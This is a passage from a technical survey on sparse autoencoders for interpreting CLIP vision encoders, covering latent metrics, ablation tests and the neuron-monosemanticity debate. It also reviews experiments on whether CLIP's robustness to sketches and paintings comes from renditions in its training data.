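An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $z$ into a long list of latent values $h$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. In the simplest version, which both Lim and colleagues and Stevens and colleagues used, these are

$$h = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

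ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the columns together are the dictionary. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ does the centring. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z - \hat{z}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

where the left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error and $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the latent values. A larger $\lambda$ makes training favour fewer and smaller values.

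The choice of $\lambda$ strongly affects how many latents are active. In a test on the class token of ViT-L/14, Lim and colleagues found an average of 29 active latents at $\lambda = 0.00008$, the setting they adopted. With no penalty, the average was 17,571, which is too many to interpret. With ten times the adopted penalty, it fell to about 6, but the reconstruction error rose from 0.0026 to 0.0069.

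A Top-k SAE limits the number of active latents directly, so it needs no penalty:

$$h = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b)\right), \qquad \hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert z - \hat{z}\rVert_2^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations, so a complicated patch can use more latents than a patch of plain sky. Training usually includes an extra loss term to revive "dead" latents, which never become active. One such term trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave.

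PatchSAE has 64 latents for each of the 768 numbers in an activation, or 49,152 in total. On average, about 149 are active for a token. A version that Lim and colleagues trained on the class token alone averaged about 25 active latents.

### A worked example: the hen latent that switches off

When an SAE limits the number of active latents, only the strongest stay active, so a change of style can change which ones those are. In a simple example, the activations have only two numbers and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the last of which is the direction for "hen". The SAE uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, does no centring, and allows only one active latent.

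A photograph of a hen gives the activation (1.2, 1.6). A drawing of the same hen adds a style offset of (−0.8, 0.6), which gives (0.4, 2.2). The SAE computes each latent's value before the competition by projecting the activation onto the latent's direction, which means multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results.

| Image | Activation | Latent (1, 0) | Latent (0, 1) | Hen latent (0.6, 0.8) | Active latent |
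|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.6 | **2.0** | hen |
| Drawing | (0.4, 2.2) | 0.4 | **2.2** | 2.0 | (0, 1) |

The projection on the hen direction is 2.0 for both images, because the style offset is at right angles to it. But for the drawing, the latent (0, 1) has a larger value, 2.2, so the hen latent's final value is zero. Someone who looked only at the final values would conclude that the encoder had stopped representing the hen.

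The SAE is working as intended. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and with only one latent allowed, it does this better for the drawing when it leaves out the hen latent. Its reconstruction is (0, 2.2), with a squared error of 0.16, while the hen latent would have given (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 1.0.

Allowing two active latents would bring back the hen latent, but the reconstruction would be (1.2, 3.8), with a squared error of 3.2, because the two active directions overlap and the reconstruction includes their shared part twice. Real SAEs learn separate encoder weights that can correct for this, though probably only for combinations that are common in the training images. In a ReLU SAE the latents don't compete, so the hen latent would keep its value here, but it would still switch off if the offset pointed far enough against its encoder direction.

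A researcher who suspects this problem can check the values before the competition, or measure the projection directly. If the projection stays steady while the latent switches off, the change is in the SAE's description of the activation, and the encoder may still carry just as much information about hens.

### Finding out what a latent responds to

After training, Lim and colleagues gathered the images that most activate each latent as its reference images. They counted a patch as active if the latent's value there exceeded 0.2 and ranked images by the number of active patches. Ranking by area favours concepts that fill the picture, so a large hen can outrank a small one that activates the latent more strongly.

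They also computed statistics for each latent. Two of these are how often it is active and its average value when it is. Another is label entropy, which measures how widely the latent's activity is spread over object classes. If $p_c$ is the share of the latent's total value that comes from reference images of class $c$, then

$$\text{label entropy} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

It is zero when all the reference images belong to one class, and about 1.39 when four classes contribute equally.

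Most of PatchSAE's latents fell into two large clusters when plotted by how often they activated and their average activation. In the cluster with rare, weak activations, many latents had high label entropy and no clear meaning. The cluster with frequent, strong activations contained more latents with a clear meaning. Among the interpretable latents, those with low entropy usually represented something specific, such as one object class, while those with high entropy represented something many classes share, such as a style. One latent responded to the written word "MILK".

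High label entropy is therefore ambiguous. A latent for line drawings would have high entropy because people draw all kinds of objects, but so would a latent that responds to nothing in particular. Lim and colleagues also used the spread of the label numbers, which in ImageNet follow a hierarchy of word meanings. A dog latent covers many breeds whose numbers are close together, while a latent for the colour blue covers labels whose numbers are far apart. The spread can't distinguish the blue latent from one that responds to nothing in particular, so someone still has to look at the images.

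### The hen pair and other datasets

In a small case study of domain change, Lim and colleagues took two images of the class "hen" from different domains and listed the ten strongest latents for each. One latent on both lists had hens as its reference images, and the patches that activated it were on the hen in both pictures. Other latents were active for only one picture and related to its style or background, such as "yellow" or "net". In this pair, the SAE represented the object with the same latent in both domains and the differences with other latents.

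This result is the opposite of the one in the worked example. However, it comes from one pair of images, and Lim and colleagues picked three interpretable latents from the lists to show. They did not count how often a class keeps its latent across many pairs.

Lim and colleagues also checked whether latents keep their meaning on datasets that PatchSAE had not trained on. The top images for a "Christmas" latent showed Christmas objects or decorations in ImageNet and in four other collections, which cover flowers, pets, food and general objects. A latent for hockey or skating gave unclear results on flowers and pets, where its average value was also low. Its value was higher on the food dataset, where the top images included one with a hockey game in the background and one of a game character on roller skates. The researchers conclude that a latent's top images show the same concept in a new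 dataset if the concept is present, and that otherwise the latent has a low value or unclear top images.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The four collections consist mostly of photographs, so they change the subject matter more than the style. Lim and colleagues separately displayed top images from ImageNet-Sketch, but reported no measurement for them. Top images also don't show how many Christmas pictures leave the latent near zero, a limitation shared with the Donald Trump neuron of 2021. In the worked example, the top images would all be hens even if only a few of the hen drawings in a collection activated the hen latent.

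Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents, also on layer 11 activations from a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet images. They found a latent that responded to photographs of car accidents and crashed planes, and also to cartoons of crashes. When they searched for an equivalent in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, the closest latent did not respond reliably to the same pictures. They suggest that captions teach CLIP to group images that look different but mean the same thing. Like the hen pair, this example was hand-picked.

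A researcher then has to name each concept from its reference images, or use CLIP's text encoder to suggest a name. The name depends on which images were available. If they are all photographs, "hen" and "photograph of a hen" fit equally well, and only images from another domain can show which is right. Researchers who already know which concepts they want to study can skip this step and train a small classifier for each one on labelled examples.

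### Testing a name by removing the latent

Reference images show a correlation. To find out whether the network uses a latent, researchers change its value and see what happens to the output. Stevens and colleagues do this in a way that leaves the rest of the activation alone. They encode and rebuild the activation, and save the reconstruction error $e = z - \hat{z}$. They then change one latent, rebuild again, and add the saved error back. If latent $i$ has value $h_i$ and direction $d_i$, setting it to zero gives

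$$z' = z - h_i\, d_i$$

Everything that the SAE failed to capture cancels out, so any change in the output comes from that one direction.

In one example, a classifier on top of CLIP labels a picture as a blue jay. The reference images for the wing's strongest latent show blue feathers. Suppressing this latent changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This result supports the name "blue feathers" more strongly than additional reference images would.

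The test is less informative when removing a latent has no effect. Another latent may carry the same information, or the information may be in the saved error, which is added back unchanged. The latent may also have been at zero already. In the worked example, removing the hen latent from the drawing's activation changes nothing, although that activation has a projection of 2.0 on the hen direction.

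To test many latents at once, Lim and colleagues replaced the layer-11 activations with PatchSAE's reconstruction and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. With all latents in place, accuracy fell from 68.25% to 64.82% because the reconstruction is imperfect. With all of them off, it was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Removing the latents most often active for each class lowered accuracy sharply, while removing randomly chosen latents made little difference until many were removed. The classifier therefore relies on the latents that describe a class, at least for photographs. Lim and colleagues also tried keeping only the top latents for each class, but this is weaker evidence because they used the class labels to choose which latents to keep.

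### How good is the description?

*Reconstruction error* is the squared distance $\lVert z - \hat{z}\rVert^2$, averaged over activations. It depends on the scale of the activations, so values from different layers or encoders are not comparable. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) corrects for this by dividing by the activations' own variance:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \hat{z}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \bar{z}\rVert^2}$$

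Here $\bar{z}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. Some papers report $R^2$, which is 1 minus FVU. On a new domain, FVU depends on which domain's mean is used. If the FVU for sketches is computed with the photographs' mean, the distance between the two domains' means counts as variance, so the FVU is lower than with the sketches' own mean.

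The *number of active latents*, written $L_0$, measures how long a description is. Allowing more active latents lowers the FVU but makes the description longer. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al.) trained SAEs on the output of a ViT-L/14 with different limits on $L_0$. The FVU was 0.69 with one latent per image, 0.33 with 20, and 0.25 with 50.

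Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction can change the encoder's behavior even when FVU is low, and a higher FVU does not always make the encoder perform worse. In Lim and colleagues' comparison, Fry's SAE lowered CLIP's contrastive loss from 1.895 to 1.775. PatchSAE lowered it from 1.962 to 1.885 but also reduced classification accuracy. Joseph and colleagues also saw the loss drop with some of their class-token SAEs, mostly in later layers, and suggest that the SAE may remove noise. But what counts as noise depends on the images. An SAE trained on ImageNet could discard information that drawings require but that doesn't help distinguish ImageNet photographs. It would then seem harmless or even helpful on photographs but hurt performance on sketches, so the test needs to be repeated in each domain.

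The *monosemanticity score* measures whether a latent sticks to one subject. Pach and colleagues take a large set of images and compute the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair, using the cosine similarity of their DINOv2 embeddings. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

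where $a_n$ is the latent's value on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A latent whose top images were all close-ups of koalas scored 0.9. To see whether people agree with the score, Pach and colleagues showed 71 participants the top images of two latents and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The participants chose the latent with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the scores were nearly equal and 93.5% when they were far apart.

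The score has a drawback for studying domain shift because it relies on DINOv2 to measure similarity. Stevens and colleagues found that DINOv2 lacked a latent that responded to both photographs and cartoons of crashes. If DINOv2 places drawings of hens far from photographs of hens, a latent that responds to hens in any medium will score lower than one that responds only to photographs of hens. The latents most relevant to robustness could then appear less focused.

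*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two whole sets of activations without an SAE. Put the activations for $n$ images in the rows of a matrix $X$, and the activations for the same images from another layer or encoder in the rows of $Y$. Subtract the mean from every column. Then the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top} Y\rVert_F}$$

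where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if one set is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, so two encoders can get a high score even if they store the same information in different coordinates. Directions with a large variance dominate the score, and a few extreme coordinates can largely determine it.

CKA can also compare photographs with matching drawings, but then the centring matters again. If every drawing's activation were the photograph's plus (−0.8, 0.6), as in the worked example, subtracting each set's mean would remove the offset and CKA would be exactly 1. The SAE in the example would still give the photograph and the drawing different latents. Both results would be correct, because CKA compares how the images in each set are arranged relative to one another, while the SAE's latents also depend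 on where the whole set lies.

### Latents that depend on the whole image

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) found in *Beyond Semantics* that a latent often doesn't describe the patch that activates it. They took two overlapping crops of the same image, shifted by one patch, so that most patches had identical pixels in both crops but a different position and slightly different surroundings. A latent that responds to what is in the patch should activate on the same pixels in both crops, while one that depends on the whole image might activate elsewhere.

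Their Contextual Dependency Score measures the movement. For each latent, they took the five images that activate it most and made two crops of each. They scaled the latent's values in the region the crops share to sum to one, which gave one map per crop. They computed the earth mover's distance between the two maps, the least total movement needed to rearrange one into the other. The score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the shared grid, averaged over the five images.

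For ViT-B/16, Ro and colleagues set the threshold between local and context-dependent latents at 0.14, which corresponds to an average movement of about 2.6 patches. Of the SAE's 24,576 latents, 17,329 fell below the threshold and 7,247 above it. The context-dependent latents were mainly active on outlier tokens, with an average activation of 83 on those tokens and under 2 on other tokens. Outlier tokens are a small number of patch tokens with unusually large activations that often appear in plain background areas, and earlier research had found that they hold information about the whole image.

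To see what the groups contribute, Ro and colleagues removed each in turn from the patch activations and trained a new linear classifier on what was left:

| Encoder | All latents | Without context-dependent latents | Without local latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

*ImageNet accuracy of the new classifiers.*

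Local latents mattered a lot for the smallest encoder. For the encoder with the highest input resolution, removing either group of latents improved accuracy, so the two groups must hold much of the same information about classes. When the task was labeling every region of an image, removing the local latents sharply lowered the score in all three encoders. Ro and colleagues used the final layer's patch tokens, which CLIP discards, so the results show what a new classifier can extract, not what CLIP's zero-shot predictions depend on.

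This finding affects how to read maps like PatchSAE's, because a latent that activates on blank paper beside a drawn hen may carry information about the whole drawing. Style is also a property of the whole image, and drawings often have plain backgrounds, so context-dependent latents are a plausible place to look for style information. Ro and colleagues did not test other domains.

### Do single neurons really mix concepts?

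Researchers assume that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they use an SAE to separate the concepts. The usual explanation for this mixing is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this assumption in an essay about language models, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata audited neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating the positive and negative values of each neuron as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main function, roughly 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata also argues that a famous neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to both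 cat faces and the fronts of cars, is responding to a V-shaped contour they share.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLPs give descriptions as sparse as an SAE's. That November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Anthropic researchers, reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

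Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the example neurons still look mixed. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called the work solid but overstated in some ways, and said the 90% can't be directly compared with the figure of about 2% from an earlier OpenAI project.

None of this evidence comes from CLIP, and the evidence from CLIP is mixed. Most of the neurons sampled in the 2021 study of a ResNet-type encoder were interpretable. Pach and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in a vision transformer. In each layer they tested, the best single coordinate had a monosemanticity score of only 0.01, while the best latent of an SAE with the same number of units scored at least 0.57.

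But their result doesn't test Cammarata's claim. They scored coordinates of the residual stream and of the embedding, which are sums of contributions from many components, whereas Arora and colleagues studied the neurons inside the MLPs. Their score is also biased against coordinates that take both positive and negative values. Rescaling such a coordinate to run from 0 to 1 puts its ordinary values near the middle, so almost every pair of images gets a substantial weight and the score is close to the average similarity of random images. A fairer test would score the MLP neurons of a CLIP encoder on drawings as well as photographs, treating each neuron's positive and negative values separately.

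## How much of CLIP's robustness comes from having seen the new domain in training?

A CLIP model trained only on photographs is less than half as accurate on drawings and paintings as one trained on the same number of ordinary web images. Much of CLIP's success on drawings and paintings therefore comes from having trained on similar images. Researchers reached this result after ruling out other explanations, and they still disagree about how much the captions contribute.

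### The same images with and without captions

CLIP's robustness could come from the number or variety of its training images, or from its captions, text prompts or contrastive loss. Before CLIP, Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted images beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. They found that the accurate classifiers with the highest effective robustness had mostly trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, although extra data did not always help.

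In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Alex Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes of CLIP's robustness one by one. They ruled out the number of training images because, in earlier results, training on a random subset of a dataset had lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tests the effect of captions on robustness using images that have both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the paper's dataset, ImageNet-Captions, pairs 463,622 ImageNet training images with the titles, descriptions and tags their uploaders wrote there. About 94% of these texts contain the name of the image's class. The paper compares a ResNet-50 CLIP model trained on the images and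 captions with the same image encoder trained as an ordinary classifier on the images and labels.

The classifier was more accurate on ImageNet, at 48.7% against CLIP's 31.5%. For a fair comparison of robustness, CLIP has to be set against classifiers of similar accuracy, which Fang and colleagues trained on smaller shares of the images:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
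|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| CLIP, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

A classifier with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would fall about halfway between the other two rows. It would score roughly 12% on ImageNet-R and 4% on ImageNet-Sketch, both slightly above CLIP's scores. CLIP is ahead only on ObjectNet, by about two points. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised CLIP's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

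Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the varied images and removing most of the language. They used 15 million images from YFCC, on which CLIP does gain effective robustness. They started with an encoder trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, close to CLIP's 37.9% and 19.9%.

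The remaining possible causes were the prompts and the loss. In more than a hundred tests with different prompts, any gain in effective robustness came with lower accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Encoders trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training images. The caption experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a small benefit from captions would be hard to detect in a model that scores 2.7% on sketches. The YFCC experiment supports the same conclusion at higher accuracy. Neither experiment shows which property of the images helps. Varied photographs might teach an encoder to recognise objects in any medium, or the encoder might recognise sketches because its training set contains drawings.

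### Removing the images most like the test set

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, the version of LAION with about 400 million images, for the images most similar to each test image. They measured similarity as the cosine between two images' embeddings in an existing CLIP encoder. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that were more similar to its training images. It correctly classified 35% of the least similar sketches and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in the training data.

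A correlation like this could arise because unusual sketches are also harder to recognise, so the researchers removed images and retrained. They did not stop at near-duplicates. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was more similar still. With $s$ for similarity, they removed an image $x$ if, for any test image $t$,

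$$s(x, t) > \max_{u\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(u, t)$$

For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketched lion had a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image with a similarity to the sketch above 0.6 would be removed. The remaining training set is then no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION without its many repeated images, and added ImageNet's training images so that the two sets could be compared directly. To make the combined set as distant from ImageNet-Sketch as ImageNet is, they removed 8.3 million images. A ViT-B/32 trained from scratch on the rest reached 44.8% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. For each of the four test sets made of photographs, it removed fewer than 400,000 images and changed accuracy little.

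These drops are small. The model trained without the 8.3 million images scored 68.3% on ImageNet. An ImageNet-trained classifier with that score would get only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, about 30 points below this CLIP model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training images that closely match the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness.

However, the procedure removes a sketch only if it is very similar to a particular test sketch. If the test set contains a sketched dog, it removes similar sketches of dogs but can leave sketches of cats. The encoder could learn what pencil lines look like from the cat sketches, learn what dogs look like from photographs, and combine the two. The researchers raised this possibility themselves, but they did not try to remove every sketch, partly because they weren't sure whether some images, such as a photograph of a tattooed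 arm, count as sketches.

### Removing the whole domain

A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), used texture to separate natural images from renditions. It classed images that kept fine texture as natural, and images with flat or simplified texture, such as most sketches, paintings and graphics, as renditions. It classed images as "ambiguous" if they had elements of both, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, or fit neither group.

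One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by hand. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time. The team trained several domain classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and kept the best one for natural images and the best one for renditions, both built on a CLIP ViT-L/14. The natural-image classifier is a fine-tuned network that chooses among the three labels, while the rendition classifier estimates how likely an image is to be a rendition.

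For a training set without drawings, wrongly keeping a drawing is worse than wrongly discarding a photograph. The team therefore set strict thresholds, at which 98% of the images that each classifier selected from a validation set were correctly classified. At these thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set and 35% of the renditions.

Applied to LAION-200M, the strict classifiers selected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, which became the datasets LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. They also gave a lower bound on how many renditions each training set contains:

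| Training set | Renditions, strict thresholds | Renditions, default thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M after the 2023 removals for all six test sets | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The second row shows why the earlier experiment had so little effect. Removing images for all six test sets at once still left about 12 million clear renditions.

The team then trained ViT-B/32 models from scratch on LAION-Natural and compared them with models trained on the same number of random images from LAION-200M. They averaged accuracy over seven rendition test sets: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, and DomainNet's paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles. They also used five natural test sets: ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and DomainNet's photographs. The figures below are for versions of these test sets from which the classifiers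 had removed images of the wrong domain.

| 57 million training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION-200M images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy fell by 22 points on renditions but was slightly higher on natural images. On most rendition test sets, the LAION-Natural model had about 0.4 times the accuracy of the model trained on random images. This ratio stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap.

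LAION-Natural leaves out both renditions and ambiguous images, but adding back only clear renditions was enough to restore accuracy (third row). This helps rule out the missing ambiguous images as the cause of the drop. Ambiguous images probably do help, though, since the random LAION-200M images did nearly as well with a smaller share of clear renditions.

Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to ImageNet-trained classifiers than ordinary CLIP models are. Including renditions in the training set made almost no difference on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. CLIP's robustness to new photographs and odd viewpoints therefore needs another explanation, such as the variety of its training photographs.

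Some of what the encoder learns from photographs transfers to drawings. Guessing would score 0.5% or less on these test sets, while the model scored 17.8% after seeing almost no drawings in training. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. But adding a few renditions still helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

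They also looked for the best mixture of the two domains while keeping the total number of images fixed. The paper reports the result inconsistently, with the main text giving the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1 and a figure caption giving 1:1 to 3:1. Only an even split falls in both ranges. They had only 16 million renditions, so they could not test large mixtures that contained many of them.

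The size of the drop is uncertain for two reasons. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in each dataset, so some objects that people often draw may be rare in LAION-Natural, which would make the drop larger than the change of style alone would cause. On the other hand, the natural-image classifier was only 95% precise on a separate test set, so LAION-Natural may contain a few million images that are not purely natural. If some of these are drawings, a training set without them would give a larger drop.

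### Do captions contribute anything?

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) disputes Fang and colleagues' claim that captions and the contrastive loss hardly matter for robustness. It argues partly from a mathematical model of a common failure, in which a classifier learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them.

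In a simple version with two classes, each image has a core feature $z_{\text{core}}$ (the cow) and a background feature $z_{\text{bg}}$ (the grass). The class is $y = 1$ or $y = -1$. The core feature varies around $y$ with variance $\sigma^2$, because cows come in many shapes and colours. The background varies much less, and it matches the class in a share $p$ of the training images. In new images, it matches only half the time. If captions describe everything in the picture, contrastive training with linear encoders gives an image approximately this similarity to the prompt for class $y$:

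$$(1 + \sigma^2)\, y\, z_{\text{core}} + (2p - 1)\, y\, z_{\text{bg}}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $p$ close to 1, the cow counts about twice as much as the grass. Minimizing the loss requires distinguishing the captions of different cows, so the encoder learns how cows vary. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to do this, and it relies more on the grass because grass is more uniform. Under the model's assumptions, the ordinary classifier gets at most 67% of new images right, the contrastive one gets at least 81%, and no classifier can exceed 85%.

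The advantage depends on what is in the captions. If every caption is just "cow", the $\sigma^2$ term disappears and the cow and the grass count about equally. Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference.

Xue and colleagues describe a second way that captions can help. Photographs of trees usually show green leaves, but a photograph of a wolf may have a bare tree in the background. The label "wolf" gives a classifier no training signal about the tree. If the caption mentions the tree, a contrastively trained model can learn from it that trees are not always green. In their model, this works only if captions mention such details often enough.

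They also ran experiments with real images from two captioned collections, MS COCO and Conceptual Captions. CLIP's loss gave more effective robustness than ordinary classification, and replacing the captions with class labels removed some of the benefit. But in these tests they trained only a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders. In a separate test with encoders trained from scratch, robustness fell when they stopped the loss from contrasting images and captions of the same class.

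The two groups draw different conclusions, but their results may be compatible. The captions in ImageNet-Captions are text that people wrote on Flickr, such as "Reflected Duck" with a few tags, and may not describe much of how the duck looks. Xue and colleagues' theory predicts little benefit from captions like that. Their theory also concerns misleading backgrounds, a different problem from recognising an object in a medium the encoder has never seen. Good captions may help an encoder learn more from the drawings in its training set, but these experiments don't show that captions can replace the drawings.

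### Changing the reference test

The size of CLIP's robustness also depends on what counts as its ordinary accuracy. Shi and colleagues, who had shown that a comparison on ImageNet-V2 can reverse when the reference test changes, proposed using two reference tests at once. One comes from ImageNet and the other from the CLIP models' own training collection. They made the second by holding out images whose captions matched ImageNet class names. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the expected accuracy used to compute its effective robustness becomes

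$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\left(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\right)$$

where expit is the inverse of the logit function, and $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ are fitted to many models.

They applied this to CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images. With ImageNet as the only reference, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. With both references, the average was zero. For models trained on YFCC, the average fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. The new formula also predicted accuracy much better. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet alone explained 22% of the variance in accuracy among the models in the LAION comparison, while both references together explained 98%.

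Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than standard classifiers. But their method assumes that LAION images are more similar to ImageNet images than the sketches in the shifted test sets are. The later count of renditions in LAION makes this doubtful. If the LAION reference test contains drawings, a model's score on it already reflects some skill at recognising drawings, and the formula subtracts that skill. The result would then fit well with the LAION-Natural experiment, since CLIP would be about as good at sketches as expected of a model trained on some.

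The method requires access to the training data, so researchers can't apply it to OpenAI's original encoders.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another approach is to keep the training data unchanged and make test images unlikely to resemble anything in it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted ImageNet photographs in six artificial ways, such as rebuilding them as mosaics of other pictures or covering them with geometric shapes. Each distortion has five levels of strength, and the task is to choose among 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat".

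The researchers checked that the images were unfamiliar by measuring their distance from LAION with FID, a standard measure of how much two image collections differ. The distance was about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C, an older test set with distortions that are common on the web, such as blur and noise.

A ViT-L/14 that began as an OpenAI CLIP model averaged 57.8%, and a ViT-B/32 that began as a CLIP model trained on LAION averaged 36.4%. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Nineteen people averaged 47.0% on the same test in a laboratory, and the best scored 55.2%. The larger CLIP-based model can therefore handle some images unlike its training data. Its scores ranged from 98.6% on a checkerboard of light and dark squares to 22.4% on images covered with small patches of other pictures.

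As with drawings, a CLIP-based model could handle distorted photographs to some extent without training on them, but did much better after training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a still larger CLIP-based model, a ViT-H/14, on distorted versions of other ImageNet photographs. Its average accuracy on distorted photographs rose from about 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs barely changed.

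LAION-C provides only indirect evidence about how CLIP handles drawings. All the CLIP models in it had been fine-tuned on labelled ImageNet images, which can change robustness. The distortions also hide or scramble parts of a photograph, whereas artists usually keep an object's outline and simplify the rest. Li and colleagues suspect that some models succeed on heavily covered images by using what remains of the background, which a sketch on blank paper lacks.

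### A sketch may be a familiar input

Given these results, neither accuracy on sketches nor similar embeddings for a drawn hen and a photographed hen show that the encoder generalised from photographs, because ordinary web images include captioned drawings as well as photographs.

An encoder trained on LAION-Natural is a better test, because it has seen few drawings, if any. Mayilvahanan and colleagues released their trained models, so researchers can compare activations in two encoders of the same design, one trained with renditions and one without. If a drawn hen and a photographed hen activate the same latent within each encoder, the shared representation probably doesn't depend on training on drawings. Controlled training on mixtures of DomainNet's domains allows a similar comparison.

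Even within a test set, some images resemble the training data more closely than others. For an encoder trained on LAION, researchers can find the closest training image to each test sketch and check whether the activations behave differently for sketches with and without a close match. An average over all of ImageNet-Sketch would hide any such difference.

An image's folder doesn't always match its domain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each test set by hand and found that 101 of the images in DomainNet's painting domain were natural and 104 were ambiguous. In its photograph domain, 111 were renditions. A latent that is active in both domains may therefore be responding to photographs in each, so researchers need to check the images before concluding that it represents an object regardless of medium.

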